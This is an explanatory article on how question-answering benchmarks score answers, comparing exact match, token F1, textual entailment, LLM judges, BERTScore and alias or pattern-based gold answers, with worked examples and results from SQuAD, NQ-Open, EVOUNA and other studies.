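# Scoring correct answers in different words: exact match, token F1 and textual entailment in question-answering evaluation

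## How a predicted answer is compared with a gold answer

A question-answering system takes a question such as "Where was George Washington born?" and returns an answer, usually a name, a date or a short phrase. To evaluate a system, researchers run it on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions whose correct answers people have already recorded. The recorded answer is called the gold answer, or sometimes the reference answer, and the system's answer is called the candidate answer.

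Someone then has to decide whether each candidate is correct. People do this well, but a benchmark can hold thousands of questions, and developers want a new score after every change to a system, so most benchmarks use a program instead. The simplest programs use string matching, which compares the characters or words of the two answers. String matching is fast, repeatable and inexpensive to run, but it can give a zero to a correct answer in different words and a high score to a wrong answer that shares most of its words with the gold answer. One proposed remedy is to compare meanings through textual entailment, which tests whether a reader who accepts one answer would also accept the other.

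How much the wording matters depends on the kind of system. Srivastava and Memon (2024), in *Towards Robust Evaluation*, distinguish extractive readers, which copy a continuous span from a given text, from generative readers, which compose an answer word by word and can go beyond the text. An extractive system has a good chance of repeating the gold answer's words if the gold answer comes from the same passage, while a generative system may state the same fact in its own words.

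### From human judges to SQuAD

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an evaluation series run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, opened a question-answering track in 1999 and used human assessors to judge the answers. Systems returned up to five ranked snippets of text per question, and the score for a question was one divided by the rank of the first correct snippet. TREC's *Question Answering Collections* explains that these judgements were hard to reuse because two systems seldom return exactly the same string, and a program cannot easily tell whether a small difference affects correctness. As a partial solution, the organisers published answer patterns, which are templates for acceptable strings, and accepted any string that matched one.

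One team in that first track, Breck, Burger and colleagues, instead counted the words that a system's response shared with a human answer key. In *A Sys Called Qanda*, they first reduced words to their stems and dropped common function words. Precision was the shared words as a fraction of the response, and recall was the shared words as a fraction of the key. If the key held several phrasings, they used the one with the highest F measure, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022) credits this work with the first use of what is now called token F1.

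The scores took their present form with the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (*SQuAD*). To build it, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) had crowdworkers read paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles, write questions about them and highlight each answer in the paragraph, which produced 107,785 question-answer pairs. Every gold answer is a span, a stretch of text copied from the passage, and systems also had to answer with a span. At least two more people answered each development and test question, so each of these questions has three or more gold answers. Rajpurkar and colleagues saw ease of evaluation as an advantage of spans over free-form answers. The span requirement made the scores reasonable, but open-domain question answering, where a system must find its own sources, later adopted them without that requirement.

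### Exact match and token F1

Exact match and token F1 both begin with a clean-up of the text. Hugging Face's *Official evaluation script for v1.1 of the SQuAD dataset* lowercases each answer, deletes punctuation, deletes the articles "a", "an" and "the", and collapses extra spaces, in that order. After this, "The Eiffel Tower." and "eiffel tower" are the same string. The clean-up is crude in places. For example, deleting the hyphen in "s-block" produces "sblock", which does not match "s block".

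Exact match (EM) is 1 if the cleaned candidate equals a cleaned gold answer, and 0 otherwise. Token F1 gives partial credit. It treats each answer as a bag of words, ignores their order, and counts the words that the two bags share; a repeated word counts as often as both answers contain it. With precision equal to shared words over candidate words, and recall equal to shared words over gold words, the harmonic mean simplifies to

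token F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in gold + words in candidate)

A system could achieve full recall by returning the whole passage, so F1 also includes precision, which penalises the extra words. When a question has several gold answers, the script scores the prediction against each and keeps the highest score. The benchmark result is the average over all questions, on a scale of 0 to 100.

Rajpurkar and colleagues mention two human answers, "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough". Suppose the first is the gold answer and the second is the candidate. The clean-up removes "the", which leaves two gold words and four candidate words. The strings differ, so EM is 0. They share two words, so precision is 2/4, recall is 2/2, and token F1 is 2 × 2 / (2 + 4), or 0.67. If another annotator had marked the longer phrase, both scores would be 1. If the longer answer were gold and the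 shorter one the candidate, token F1 would still be 0.67 because the formula is symmetric, so the score reflects the difference in length but not which answer contains more information.

Even people who agree on an answer often word it differently. Rajpurkar and colleagues took one annotator's answer to each test question as the prediction and scored it against the other annotators' answers. Humans scored 77.0 on exact match and 86.8 on token F1, losing points mostly because one person included a phrase that another left out.

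Exact match and token F1 are separate scores, though writers sometimes conflate them as "exact-match F1". Papers very often report both, and *FAIR-RAG* (2025) calls the pair standard practice. The two scores are equal when the gold and predicted answers are one word each, and differ more as answers get longer.

Token F1 also differs from BLEU and ROUGE, two families of scores that came to question answering from machine translation and summarisation. Token F1 counts only matching single words, while BLEU in its usual form also counts matching sequences of two, three and four words. ROUGE-L, a variant of ROUGE, measures the longest series of words found in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. "Man bites dog" and "dog bites man" have a token F1 of 1, but they share no two-word sequence and their longest common series is one word. Benchmarks tend to use BLEU and ROUGE when the gold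 answers are free prose. One example in Srivastava and Memon's survey is MS MARCO, a set of search-engine questions whose answers human editors wrote in their own words.

Exact match and token F1 are still in use a decade after SQuAD, now often alongside an LLM judge, a general language model that receives the question, the gold answer and the candidate and decides whether the candidate is correct. *M3Exam* (2026), a test of memory in AI assistants, computes token F1 as SQuAD does. *MemRR* (2026) uses both token F1 and an LLM judge, as the two widely used measures. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) scores search questions by exact match first and uses an LLM judge only when exact match fails.

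Papers that report the same metric may clean up answers differently before comparing them, and their scores are comparable only if the clean-up was the same. For exact match, *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) lower-cases the text and trims spaces at both ends, but does not mention removing articles or punctuation. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) gives "The country is Sweden" a token F1 of 0.40 against the gold answer "Sweden", which is correct if "the" counts as a word. SQuAD's clean-up removes "the", which would raise the score to 0.50.

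### Natural language inference

Unlike string matching, natural language inference (NLI) takes the meaning of words into account. The task is to decide how one text, the premise, bears on another, the hypothesis. The label is *entailment* if a reader who accepts the premise would accept the hypothesis as true, *contradiction* if that reader would reject it as false, and *neutral* if the reader could not tell from the premise whether it is true or false.

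Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, built a collection of 570,152 sentence pairs that made it practical to train neural networks on this task. They showed crowdworkers the caption of a photograph and asked them to write one new caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", their instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of an entailed sentence, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as a neutral one and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as a contradiction.

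One answer can entail another without being entailed by it. "Washington was born in Virginia" entails "Washington was born in the United States", but the reverse is not true. A test for whether two answers mean the same thing therefore has to check that each entails the other, which is called two-way entailment. Token F1 is symmetric, so it cannot distinguish one direction from the other.

The Virginia example also depends on a fact about geography that neither sentence contains, which the usual definition of entailment allows. Under the guidelines of TAC (2011), a US government evaluation, a text entails a hypothesis if a reader would typically infer from the text that the hypothesis is most likely true, given a common understanding of language and background knowledge. This standard is looser than logical proof, and people apply it unevenly. When Bowman and colleagues had five people label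 each of about 57,000 pairs, at least three agreed on 98% of the pairs, but all five agreed on only 58%. Agreement was lowest for the neutral label.

Entailment labels can be hard to assign when it is unclear whether two sentences are about the same thing. Bowman and colleagues give the example of one sentence reporting that a boat sank in the Pacific and another reporting that a boat sank in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they describe the same boat; otherwise the label is neutral. Two answers to the same question usually avoid this problem because the question establishes what both are about, which is one reason to consider the question when comparing them.

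An NLI model is a classifier trained on such pairs. Given a premise and a hypothesis, it outputs three probabilities that add up to 1, for instance 0.90 for entailment, 0.08 for neutral and 0.02 for contradiction. To judge an answer, a developer either takes the label with the highest probability or sets a minimum for the entailment probability.

### Two settings for the comparison

Answer comparison is more familiar as a way to score a system on a benchmark, but it is also used to check text that a model has generated, such as a summary of a news article or a reply based on a document. A program produces questions from the generated text, a question-answering system answers them from the source, and the answers are compared with those in the generated text. Suppose a summary gives 1998 as the year a company was founded. The program produces the question "When was the company founded?", and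 the system finds the answer "1997" in the source. The mismatch shows that the source does not support the summary's claim. If the answer in the source had been "the late nineties", exact match would wrongly have reported a mismatch too. Bulian and colleagues suggest that a better comparison could replace token F1 in this kind of checking, and one such checking method, Q-squared, already uses an NLI model to compare answers.

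On a benchmark, a person supplies the gold answer. When generated text is checked against its source, a program extracts an answer from the source to use as the gold answer, and it may extract the wrong one. A false rejection, which marks a correct answer wrong, lowers a system's score on a benchmark, but in checking generated text it labels a faithful text as unfaithful.

### Testing the evaluator

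To test a program that judges answers, researchers have annotators mark a set of candidate answers as correct or incorrect, run the program on the same answers, and compare the two sets of judgments.

Breck, Burger and colleagues describe an early trial of automatic scoring in *How to Evaluate Your Question Answering System Every Day*. They built a scorer, Qaviar, that accepted a response if it contained a large enough share of the content words in the answer key, and ran it on 37,927 responses that TREC assessors had already judged. With the threshold set just above a quarter of the key's words, Qaviar rejected 372 correct responses and accepted 2,125 wrong ones, by the paper's counts. Its accuracy, the share of its verdicts that matched the human ones, was 93%. That figure is high partly because 32,159 of the responses were wrong. A program that rejected everything would have reached 85%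 on the same counts (the paper's text gives 78%). The answer key was also partly based on responses the assessors had accepted, so the two sets of verdicts were not independent.

Agreement F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall over verdicts. Precision is the share of answers accepted by the program that humans also accepted, and recall is the share of answers accepted by humans that the program also accepted. A program that rejects every answer scores 0, so agreement F1 does not reward that strategy. Qaviar's counts give 0.81. But agreement F1 also depends on the proportion of correct answers. The LLM judge in *AMA-Bench* (2026) matched human labels on 300 answers with an accuracy of 92.67%, about the same as Qaviar's, and an agreement F1 of 94.53%. Most of those answers were correct, which raises agreement F1. Both accuracy and agreement F1 are hard to interpret without the proportion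 of correct answers. Cohen's kappa, a third measure, corrects for the agreement expected by chance. For the LLM judge in *ListQA* (2026), 92.8% raw agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.793.

Token F1 is a graded score, so computing its accuracy requires a cut-off above which an answer counts as correct. Bulian and colleagues' human ratings cover only answers that were not exact matches. On the test portion of these ratings, token F1 matched the human verdict 76% of the time with a cut-off of 0.5 and 83% of the time with a cut-off tuned on training data. Correlation needs no cut-off because it measures whether higher scores go with favourable human verdicts.

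Benchmarks are often used to rank systems, so researchers can also correlate the rankings themselves. Kendall's tau takes every pair of systems, subtracts the number of pairs that two rankings order differently from the number they order alike, and divides by the total number of pairs. Qaviar's ranking of 41 TREC runs had a tau of 0.920 with the official one, compared with an average of 0.956 for rankings by a single human assessor. String matching can agree much less closely with human judgment. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, ranked twelve newer systems and found a tau with human judgment of 0.23 for exact match and 0.37 for token F1. However, many of these systems scored within a few points of one another, so small errors could easily reverse their order.

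"F1" thus has two meanings in this literature. Token F1 measures the overlap of words between two answers, and agreement F1 measures the overlap of verdicts between a program and people. A paper can use agreement F1 to report how well verdicts based on token F1 match people's verdicts. *ListQA* also uses F1 to score the items of a list, so it helps to check how an "F1" in a results table is defined before comparing it with other scores.

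## Where exact match and token F1 misjudge answers

Bulian and colleagues collected SQuAD examples in which string matching scores acceptable answers too low or wrong answers too high. The table below gives six of them, with shortened questions and token F1 recomputed using SQuAD's clean-up. Exact match is 0 in every row.

| Question | Gold answer | Candidate | Token F1 | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
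| Whose army liberated Warsaw in 1806? | Napoleon's | Napoleon | 0 | yes |
| How much will sea levels rise by 2100? | 50–140 cm | 0.5–1.4 m | 0 | yes |
| How are NP and co-NP believed to be related? | NP is not equal to co-NP | P is not equal to NP | 0.83 | no |
| Apart from sunny days, what is typical of Southern California's weather? | infrequent rain | rain | 0.67 | no |
| What types of teachers are retiring the most? | secondary school teachers | secondary school | 0.80 | yes |
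| Why is Warsaw's flora so rich in species? | location | the location of Warsaw within the border region of several big floral regions | 0.17 | yes |

"Napoleon's" and "Napoleon" score 0 because the clean-up deletes the apostrophe, which leaves "napoleons" and "napoleon", and token F1 gives no credit for words that differ by one letter. The two sea-level ranges are the same measurement in different units, but they share no words. The clean-up also deletes decimal points, so "1.4 m" and "14 m" both become "14 m" and count as an exact match.

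Token F1 can also score a wrong answer too high, as in the example about NP and co-NP, two classes of computational problems. The answer "P is not equal to NP" is about a different pair of classes from the gold answer, "NP is not equal to co-NP". But each answer has six words after the clean-up and they share five, so token F1 is 2 × 5 / (6 + 6), or 0.83. "NP is equal to co-NP" directly contradicts the gold answer but lacks only the word "not", so it would score even higher, at 2 × 5 / (6 + 5), or 0.91. Token F1 gives every word the same weight, although a single word can decide whether an answer is right.

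"Secondary school" is acceptable only because the question already mentions teachers. If the question had been "Who is retiring the most?", it would name a type of institution instead of a group of people. Token F1 would be 0.80 either way, because the formula does not use the question. Occasionally the source passage matters too. In one SQuAD passage, Nikola Tesla predicts that "Queen Bees", a metaphor for women, will run the world, so "Queen Bees" is an acceptable substitute for the gold answer "women". Bulian and colleagues inspected 100 examples and estimated that only 2–3% required a close look at the passage.

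The weather example shows why symmetry is a problem. "Rain" leaves out the word that makes the gold answer true. If the two answers were swapped, the candidate would be better than the gold answer but would get the same score. The acceptable answer "movement of the monsoon trough" also scores 0.67 against "monsoon trough", so no token F1 cut-off can accept it and reject "rain".

### Defining an acceptable answer

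Counting these errors requires a definition of an acceptable answer. Bulian and colleagues call theirs answer equivalence. Given a question and a passage, a second answer is good in place of a first if it meets two conditions:

1. It contains at least the same relevant information as the first answer, and omits none of it.
2. It adds no misleading information and no excessive superfluous information.

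This relation is asymmetric, despite its name. A candidate answer gets full credit if it adds relevant detail to the gold answer or removes something misleading from it, but no credit if it leaves out relevant detail.

Annotators applied the definition through a series of yes/no questions. They saw the question, a Wikipedia passage, the gold answer (labelled the first answer) and the candidate (the second answer), and had to say:

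1. whether the second answer was completely different;
2. whether it would convey at least the same information to the person asking, with nothing important left out and nothing misleading or superfluous added;
3. whether it removed important information;
4. whether it added misleading or excessive information.

The rating ended if the annotator answered "yes" to question 1 or question 2. The candidate counted as equivalent if the annotator answered "no" to question 1 and "yes" to question 2. The instructions avoided the word "equivalent" so that annotators would not apply their own definition of it. An earlier version just asked whether the second answer could replace the first, which often confused people.

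The candidate answers came from systems that copy spans from a passage. For SQuAD's training questions, the researchers trained five models, each on four-fifths of the data, and had each answer the remaining fifth. For the development questions, they used three published systems, BiDAF, XLNet and Luke. They discarded exact matches and collected 23,260 ratings of 17,655 combinations of question, passage, gold answer and candidate. Two ratings of the same combination agreed 92% of the time.

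### Scores for copied answers

Overall, the annotators judged 55% of the non-matching pairs equivalent. Among candidates that matched none of the gold answers, 40% of BiDAF's were equivalent to a gold answer, compared with 66% of XLNet's and 67% of Luke's. BiDAF was the weakest of the three systems, so an answer that exact match marked wrong was more likely to be acceptable if it came from a stronger system.

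Bulian and colleagues then used the ratings to calculate each system's accuracy on the full development set.

| System | Exact match | Token F1 | Human verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 71.6 | 80.8 | 83.3 |
| XLNet | 88.6 | 94.2 | 96.7 |
| Luke | 89.8 | 95.0 | 96.8 |

Exact match understated accuracy by 7 to 12 points. Luke's error rate was 10.2% under exact match but 3.2% under human judgment, so roughly two-thirds of its recorded errors were acceptable answers. The systems ranked in the same order under human judgment, but Luke's lead over XLNet shrank from 1.2 points to 0.1, which is within the margin of error.

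Token F1 came within about 2.5 points of the human figure for all three systems. The averages are close partly because token F1 gives partial credit to wrong answers, which offsets some of the credit it withholds from correct ones, so it can still be unreliable for individual answers. The average also depends on having several gold answers per question. SQuAD's development questions have three on average, and with only one gold answer each, token F1 fell by a further 7.5 to 7.7 points. It would then have understated each system's accuracy by nearly 10 points.

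On a scale from 0 to 1, an answer scoring 0.6 also appears twice as good as one scoring 0.3. The human verdicts do not support this, although the paper describes them inconsistently. According to one passage, almost all answers with a token F1 above zero were equivalent, but according to another, every band above zero contained only a sizeable portion of equivalent answers.

Token F1 agreed with the human verdicts on 83% of examples when the cut-off was tuned to 0.2. About 45% of the test examples were equivalent, so by a rough calculation, at least 72% of the answers scoring above 0.2 must have been equivalent, even if every disagreement was a false acceptance. That is a clear majority, but it does not establish "almost all". Agreement was lower with a cut-off of 0.5, which means that most answers scoring between 0.2 and 0.5 were equivalent, yet token F1 gives them less than half credit.

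### Answers in full sentences

Language models often answer in full sentences, and the extra words lower token F1. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a question about a video game's release date, with the gold answer "8 September 2010". The reply "Amnesia: The Dark Descent was released on September 8, 2010" is correct, but its exact match is 0. After the clean-up, only three of its nine words are in the gold answer, so its token F1 is 0.50. The wrong date "8 September 2011" would score higher, at 0.67.

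In 2023, Kamalloo and colleagues measured how much this mattered, using models that are now long out of date. They sampled 301 questions from NQ-Open, a benchmark of questions people typed into Google, and collected answers from twelve systems, which gave them 1,490 distinct question-answer pairs. Ten systems retrieved passages before answering. The other two, versions of OpenAI's early language model InstructGPT, answered without retrieving any.

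Two of the researchers judged every pair, using a search engine when necessary. They did not know which system had produced an answer or whether it was a gold answer. They disagreed on 202 pairs (13.6%), and a third person settled those. The team then added the accepted answers to the gold answers and scored the systems again.

Average accuracy was 24 points higher by human verdict than by exact match. The gap was largest for InstructGPT with a zero-shot prompt, which contained no examples. It scored 12.6% by exact match and 71.4% by human verdict. Its token F1 was 27.5, so partial credit closed only a small part of the gap. With a few-shot prompt, which began with 64 sample questions and answers, InstructGPT scored 33.9% by exact match and 75.8% by human verdict. The samples raised exact match by 21 points but human-judged accuracy by only 4, so most of the exact-match gain came from answers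 that were closer in form to the gold answers.

One alternative to exact match for long answers is containment, which accepts a candidate if a gold answer appears anywhere inside it. Wang and colleagues used both rules in EVOUNA, a dataset for testing evaluators. They first removed questions whose answers change over time or whose gold answers were malformed, which left 3,020 questions from Natural Questions, the source of NQ-Open, and 1,938 from TriviaQA. Five systems answered each question, producing 24,790 answers. Exact match was applied to DPR+FiD, a retrieval system that gives short answers, and containment to the other four systems, all language models.

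The EVOUNA team also judged the answers itself. A second annotator checked 500 answers from each system on each benchmark, and Cohen's kappa was at least 0.86 every time. Under the guidelines, annotators had to mark misspelled answers wrong, judge only the direct answer and not any explanation after it, and follow the gold answer even when it contained a factual error. EVOUNA's human scores thus measure agreement with the gold answers, whereas Kamalloo and colleagues' annotators could look up the facts and overrule the gold answers.

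| System | Natural Questions: string | Natural Questions: human | TriviaQA: string | TriviaQA: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR+FiD | 59.2 | 68.9 | 73.5 | 81.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 50.7 | 65.5 | 71.0 | 78.4 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 57.9 | 73.0 | 76.7 | 84.5 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 61.8 | 78.8 | 82.1 | 90.2 |
| Bing Chat | 65.4 | 79.9 | 81.6 | 89.6 |

Containment does not penalise long answers, but it still understated the language models' accuracy by 15 to 17 points on Natural Questions and by 7 to 8 points on TriviaQA. Nearly all the errors were false rejections. Across the five systems on Natural Questions, 14.7% of all answers were correct but rejected, and 1.1% were wrong but accepted. This means string matching rejected about one in five correct answers and accepted about one in 25 wrong answers.

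The false acceptances mostly came from replies that contain the gold answer but don't present it as correct. Wang and colleagues give the example of a reply to the question of who wrote *The Great Gatsby*. It says that Ernest Hemingway and F. Scott Fitzgerald were close friends but that Hemingway wrote *The Old Man and the Sea*. Containment accepts this reply because it includes Fitzgerald's name. Such cases are rare, which suggests that high scores for wrong answers are mainly a weakness of token F1, while exact match and containment mainly err by rejecting correct answers.

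### Why correct answers fail to match

Kamalloo and colleagues sorted the 493 answers that people had accepted and exact match had rejected.

| Reason for the mismatch | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning in different words | 50.3% | "citizens" and "ordinary citizens" |
| Question with several possible answers or parts | 20.6% | "the United States Postal Service" as an example of a government monopoly, missing from the gold answers |
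| Different level of detail | 15.0% | "1960" and "July 4, 1960" |
| Ambiguous question or incorrect gold answer | 14% | "K'iche" as the gold answer for Mexico's largest ethnic group |

Within the largest group, added or omitted words, as in "ordinary citizens", made up 11.4% of all mismatches. Another 10.1% were explanatory answers that contained the gold answer word for word, such as "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" for "1995". Different forms of a name, such as "B. R. Ambedkar" for "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar", made up 9.3%. Kamalloo and colleagues point out that many of these differences are shallow enough for a pattern to capture.

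The kinds of errors string matching makes depend on how a system phrases its answers. Wang and colleagues classified 100 of these errors per system on Natural Questions. For DPR+FiD, 48% were partial matches, such as "Leonardo" for "Leonardo da Vinci", and 29% were paraphrases. For ChatGPT-4, 10% were partial matches and 60% were paraphrases. A list of alternative names would help with many of the errors in scoring DPR+FiD, but with fewer of those in scoring ChatGPT-4.

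Other evaluators accepted many of the 493 answers that exact match had rejected:

- BEM, a small model that Bulian and colleagues trained on their ratings, still rejected 217.
- InstructGPT, used as an LLM judge, still rejected 149.
- GPT-4, given the same prompt, still rejected 137.

These counts cover only false rejections, and all three evaluators also accepted some long answers that contained false claims. The evaluators corrected most of the mismatches caused by wording or level of detail. They did less well on questions with several possible answers, and hardly better than exact match on ambiguous questions and questions with incorrect gold answers. In those cases the gold answer is incomplete or wrong, so a better comparison with it does not help much. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports the same limit for LLM judges when the gold answers are their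 only reference.

### Effects on rankings

String matching can rank systems incorrectly because it underrates some more than others. In Kamalloo and colleagues' study, exact match put the two versions of InstructGPT in the last two places, while human judges put the few-shot version first and the zero-shot version joint fourth. These two systems are the main reason the rank correlation between exact match and human judgment was weak. Without them, the paper's accuracies give a Kendall's tau of about 0.65 instead of 0.23. Exact match was a much better guide to the ranking of the ten retrieval systems, which differed less in how they wrote their answers.

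Wang and colleagues conclude that string matching and human judgment rank systems very differently, but the accuracies in the EVOUNA table show little disagreement. The two rankings are identical on TriviaQA. On Natural Questions, only DPR+FiD and ChatGPT-3.5 change places, and DPR+FiD was the one system scored by exact match instead of containment. Another table in the paper gives different human scores for the same systems, and with those scores the rankings on Natural Questions differ more. The scores used here are those quoted in the paper's text.

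String matching works better on *CUS-QA* (2025), a dataset of questions about local knowledge. On its text questions, overlap scores such as BLEU and ROUGE-L correlated with human verdicts at above 0.85 when the researchers compared whole systems. They attribute this to the many names among the answers, since a name leaves less room for rewording. The correlations were generally lower for individual answers, so a score can rank systems well and still be unreliable for any one answer.

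### Measurements on newer models

String scores still understate the accuracy of newer models. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) tested 36 open-weight models, with up to 70 billion parameters, on 15 tasks. Four of the tasks, including SQuAD 2.0, required the model to find an answer in a passage. The researchers prompted each model to end with "Final answer:" followed by the exact span from the passage. A program then extracted the span and scored it with ROUGE-L, which, like token F1, measures overlap with the gold answer.

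To estimate true accuracy, a large language model judged each answer against the gold answer. It agreed with human judges in 97.5% of 3,212 checks, so its errors are unlikely to explain differences of 20 points or more. Averaged over the four passage-based tasks, the string score was 28.7 points too low for Gemma-3 27B, 25.1 for Qwen-3 32B and 18.4 for Llama-3 70B. These models nearly always followed the "Final answer:" format, so almost none of the shortfall came from failed extraction. However, they often put too many words after "Final answer:".

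On SQuAD 2.0, the shortfall ranged from 10.3 points for LFM-2 350M, one of the smallest models, to 45.5 points for Phi-4 14B, which fell 18 places in the ranking as a result. Llama-3 70B lost 27.8 points but rose six places because models ranked near it lost more.

Some benchmarks now report scoring errors alongside their results. *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a set of riddles from many cultures, gives each model's exact-match accuracy, its accuracy after native speakers or a jury have accepted additional answers, and the share of correct responses that exact match marked wrong.

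## The case for keeping string matching

String matching takes very little computation and gives the same result every time, and anyone who doubts a score can see which words produced it. Many of its errors have simple causes, such as a missing alternative name, a date in a different order or a few extra words. Developers can often fix these without training or prompting a model, so errors alone don't justify replacing exact match and token F1.

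Breck and colleagues built Qaviar because a team that spends the day scoring answers by hand has no time to improve its system. In a sample of 990 responses, they examined 72 on which Qaviar and the TREC assessors disagreed. They thought Qaviar was wrong in 38 cases and the assessors arguably wrong in seven, and found the other 27 hard to decide. Half of Qaviar's 38 errors involved numbers. As one fix, they suggested storing a range in the answer key, such as 1.35 to 1.45 billion for a gold answer of 1.4 billion, though this would make more work for whoever writes the key.

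Voorhees and Tice (2000), in *Building a Question Answering Test Collection*, found that human assessors also had legitimate differences of opinion about whether a response answered a question, but that comparisons between systems remained stable. A scorer can therefore misjudge some answers and still compare systems correctly, as long as its errors don't fall mainly on certain systems. String matching often fails this condition when systems phrase their answers differently, so a fix needs to make the score depend less on phrasing.

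### Token F1 compared with BERTScore

A replacement also has to work better than token F1, and BERTScore, an early candidate from machine translation, did not. BERTScore uses BERT, a neural language model, to represent each word as a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words. It then pairs the most similar words in the two texts and calculates precision, recall and F1 from the similarities, so a synonym can get credit.

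Chen, Stanovsky and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Question Answering Evaluation*, tested BERTScore on answers from three datasets. They left out exact matches, and two of the authors rated from 1 to 5 how closely each remaining answer captured the information in the gold answer. The researchers then used Spearman's correlation to measure how similarly BERTScore and the ratings ordered the answers.

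On ROPES, the only dataset with answers copied from a passage, token F1 had a correlation of 0.59 with the human ratings, compared with 0.45 for BERTScore. METEOR did best on the other two datasets, which had generated answers, with correlations of 0.75 and 0.64 compared with BERTScore's 0.73 and 0.41. METEOR extends word overlap by also matching synonyms and words with the same stem, and it gives recall more weight than precision. A version of BERTScore that included the question and passage did about as well as the original.

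Chen and colleagues call token F1 reasonable for many datasets with copied answers, but the only such dataset they tested, ROPES, was a hard case for it. About 400 of the 500 ROPES answers received the lowest rating, and the questions usually offer two options with words in common. For example, the wrong answer "tip A" has a token F1 of 0.67 against the gold answer "tip B". The score is this high partly because the clean-up deletes the "A" as an article; with the letter kept, it would be 0.50. Chen and colleagues also concluded that more free-form answers would require measures that go beyond matching words.

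Later tests of BERTScore gave similar results. In Bulian and colleagues' test data, it matched the human verdict 71% of the time with a tuned cut-off, compared with 83% for token F1. Wang and colleagues found that, for all five systems on Natural Questions, BERTScore agreed with people less often than string matching did. These results are evidence against general similarity scores, but not against models trained or prompted specifically to judge answers.

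### More gold answers

The most direct fix is to collect more gold answers. Exact match and token F1 take a candidate's best score across the gold answers, so adding one can raise the score but never lower it. Bulian and colleagues measured the effect on SQuAD by scoring three systems with one gold answer per question, then with all the gold answers, an average of three per question. They repeated the comparison using BEM, their trained matching model, to score the systems.

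| System | Token F1, one gold answer | Token F1, all gold answers | BEM, one gold answer | Human verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 73.3 | 80.8 | 80.4 | 83.3 |
| XLNet | 86.6 | 94.2 | 92.1 | 96.7 |
| Luke | 87.3 | 95.0 | 93.0 | 96.8 |

Using all the gold answers closed at least three-quarters of the gap between token F1 and human judgment. It also brought token F1 closer to human judgment than BEM was with one gold answer, although BEM with all the gold answers came closest. On this evidence, a developer with one gold answer per question could gain as much from collecting two more as from adopting BEM.

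However, Bulian and colleagues note that extra answers are expensive to annotate and bring diminishing returns, because the full list of correct answers may be long. SQuAD is also a favourable case, because its annotators and systems all copied from the same passage, which limits the ways to word an answer. A generative system can word an answer in many more ways.

### Aliases from a knowledge base

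A program can collect some alternative answers. Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber (2021), in *What's in a Name?*, looked up each gold answer in Freebase, a large database of people, places and things, and added every alias listed there. "Sun Life Stadium", for instance, gained "Joe Robbie Stadium", "Land Shark Stadium" and several other names. A candidate then counted as an exact match if it equalled any name on the longer list. For TriviaQA, the main results used the Wikipedia aliases already included in the benchmark.

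Si and colleagues tested a system that had to find its own passages, and then checked 50 newly accepted answers per benchmark by hand.

| Benchmark | Gold answers with aliases | Exact match before | Exact match after | New acceptances confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 88% | 49.9 | 54.7 | 50 of 50 |
| Natural Questions | 72% | 34.9 | 36.4 | 48 of 50 |
| SQuAD | 32% | 18.9 | 19.6 | 47 of 50 |

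Nearly all the newly accepted answers were correct, but the gain was substantial only on TriviaQA, where 93% of answers are named entities. The source of the aliases also matters. In a separate comparison on TriviaQA, aliases from Freebase raised exact match by 2.4 points and those from Wikipedia by 4.8.

Kamalloo and colleagues point out that a knowledge base is unlikely to contain numbers or common phrases, and that a gold answer may not match the name of its own entry. In their sample, different forms of a name accounted for only 9.3% of the correct answers that exact match rejected, so even a complete list of names would leave most of those answers rejected.

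An alias can also be wrong for a particular question. One SQuAD question asks for the semi-official nickname of Everton football club, and the gold answer is "the people's club". The alias list adds "Everton F.C.", so an answer that repeats the club's name would be marked correct. Freebase even supplied "France" as an alias for "Paris". *CFMatch* (2024), which trains a small classifier to compare answers, makes alias expansion optional because it requires more resources.

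Alias lists can also help an LLM judge. *Return or Revise?* (2026) includes all the accepted aliases in the judge's prompt and instructs the judge to check whether the candidate answer is equivalent to one of them.

### Gold answers written as patterns

An annotator can write a regular expression, a pattern that describes many strings at once, instead of listing every variant. The pattern "(8 September|September 8),? 2010" covers the date in either order, with or without a comma. It would accept "released on September 8, 2010", which containment rejects when the gold answer is "8 September 2010". Patterns need care, because a program that searches for this one anywhere in an answer would also find it inside "18 September 2010" unless the annotator adds a symbol for the start of a word.

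Kamalloo and colleagues tested regular expressions as gold answers on CuratedTREC 2002, a set of 444 questions from the TREC track. They used the seven of their systems that could answer these questions without further training, and people judged the 1,872 distinct answers. The regular expressions ranked the systems in the same order as the human judges, except for the two versions of InstructGPT. But they were too strict, and underestimated accuracy by 9.9 points on average.

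An error of that size can change a comparison. LCCmain2002, a system from the 2002 TREC track, scored 88.1%, higher than all seven newer systems when those were scored by pattern matching. When human annotators judged the newer systems' answers, both versions of InstructGPT scored 2 to 3 points higher than LCCmain2002. But the annotators did not judge LCCmain2002's answers, so its score could not rise from a more lenient reading.

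Patterns did less well in an earlier test on systems submitted to TREC. Lin (2005), in *Evaluation of Resources for Question Answering Evaluation*, found that rankings based on patterns alone had a Kendall's tau of 0.82 with the official ranking in 2002 and 0.81 in 2003. Part of the difference arose because TREC also required a supporting document, which answer patterns cannot check.

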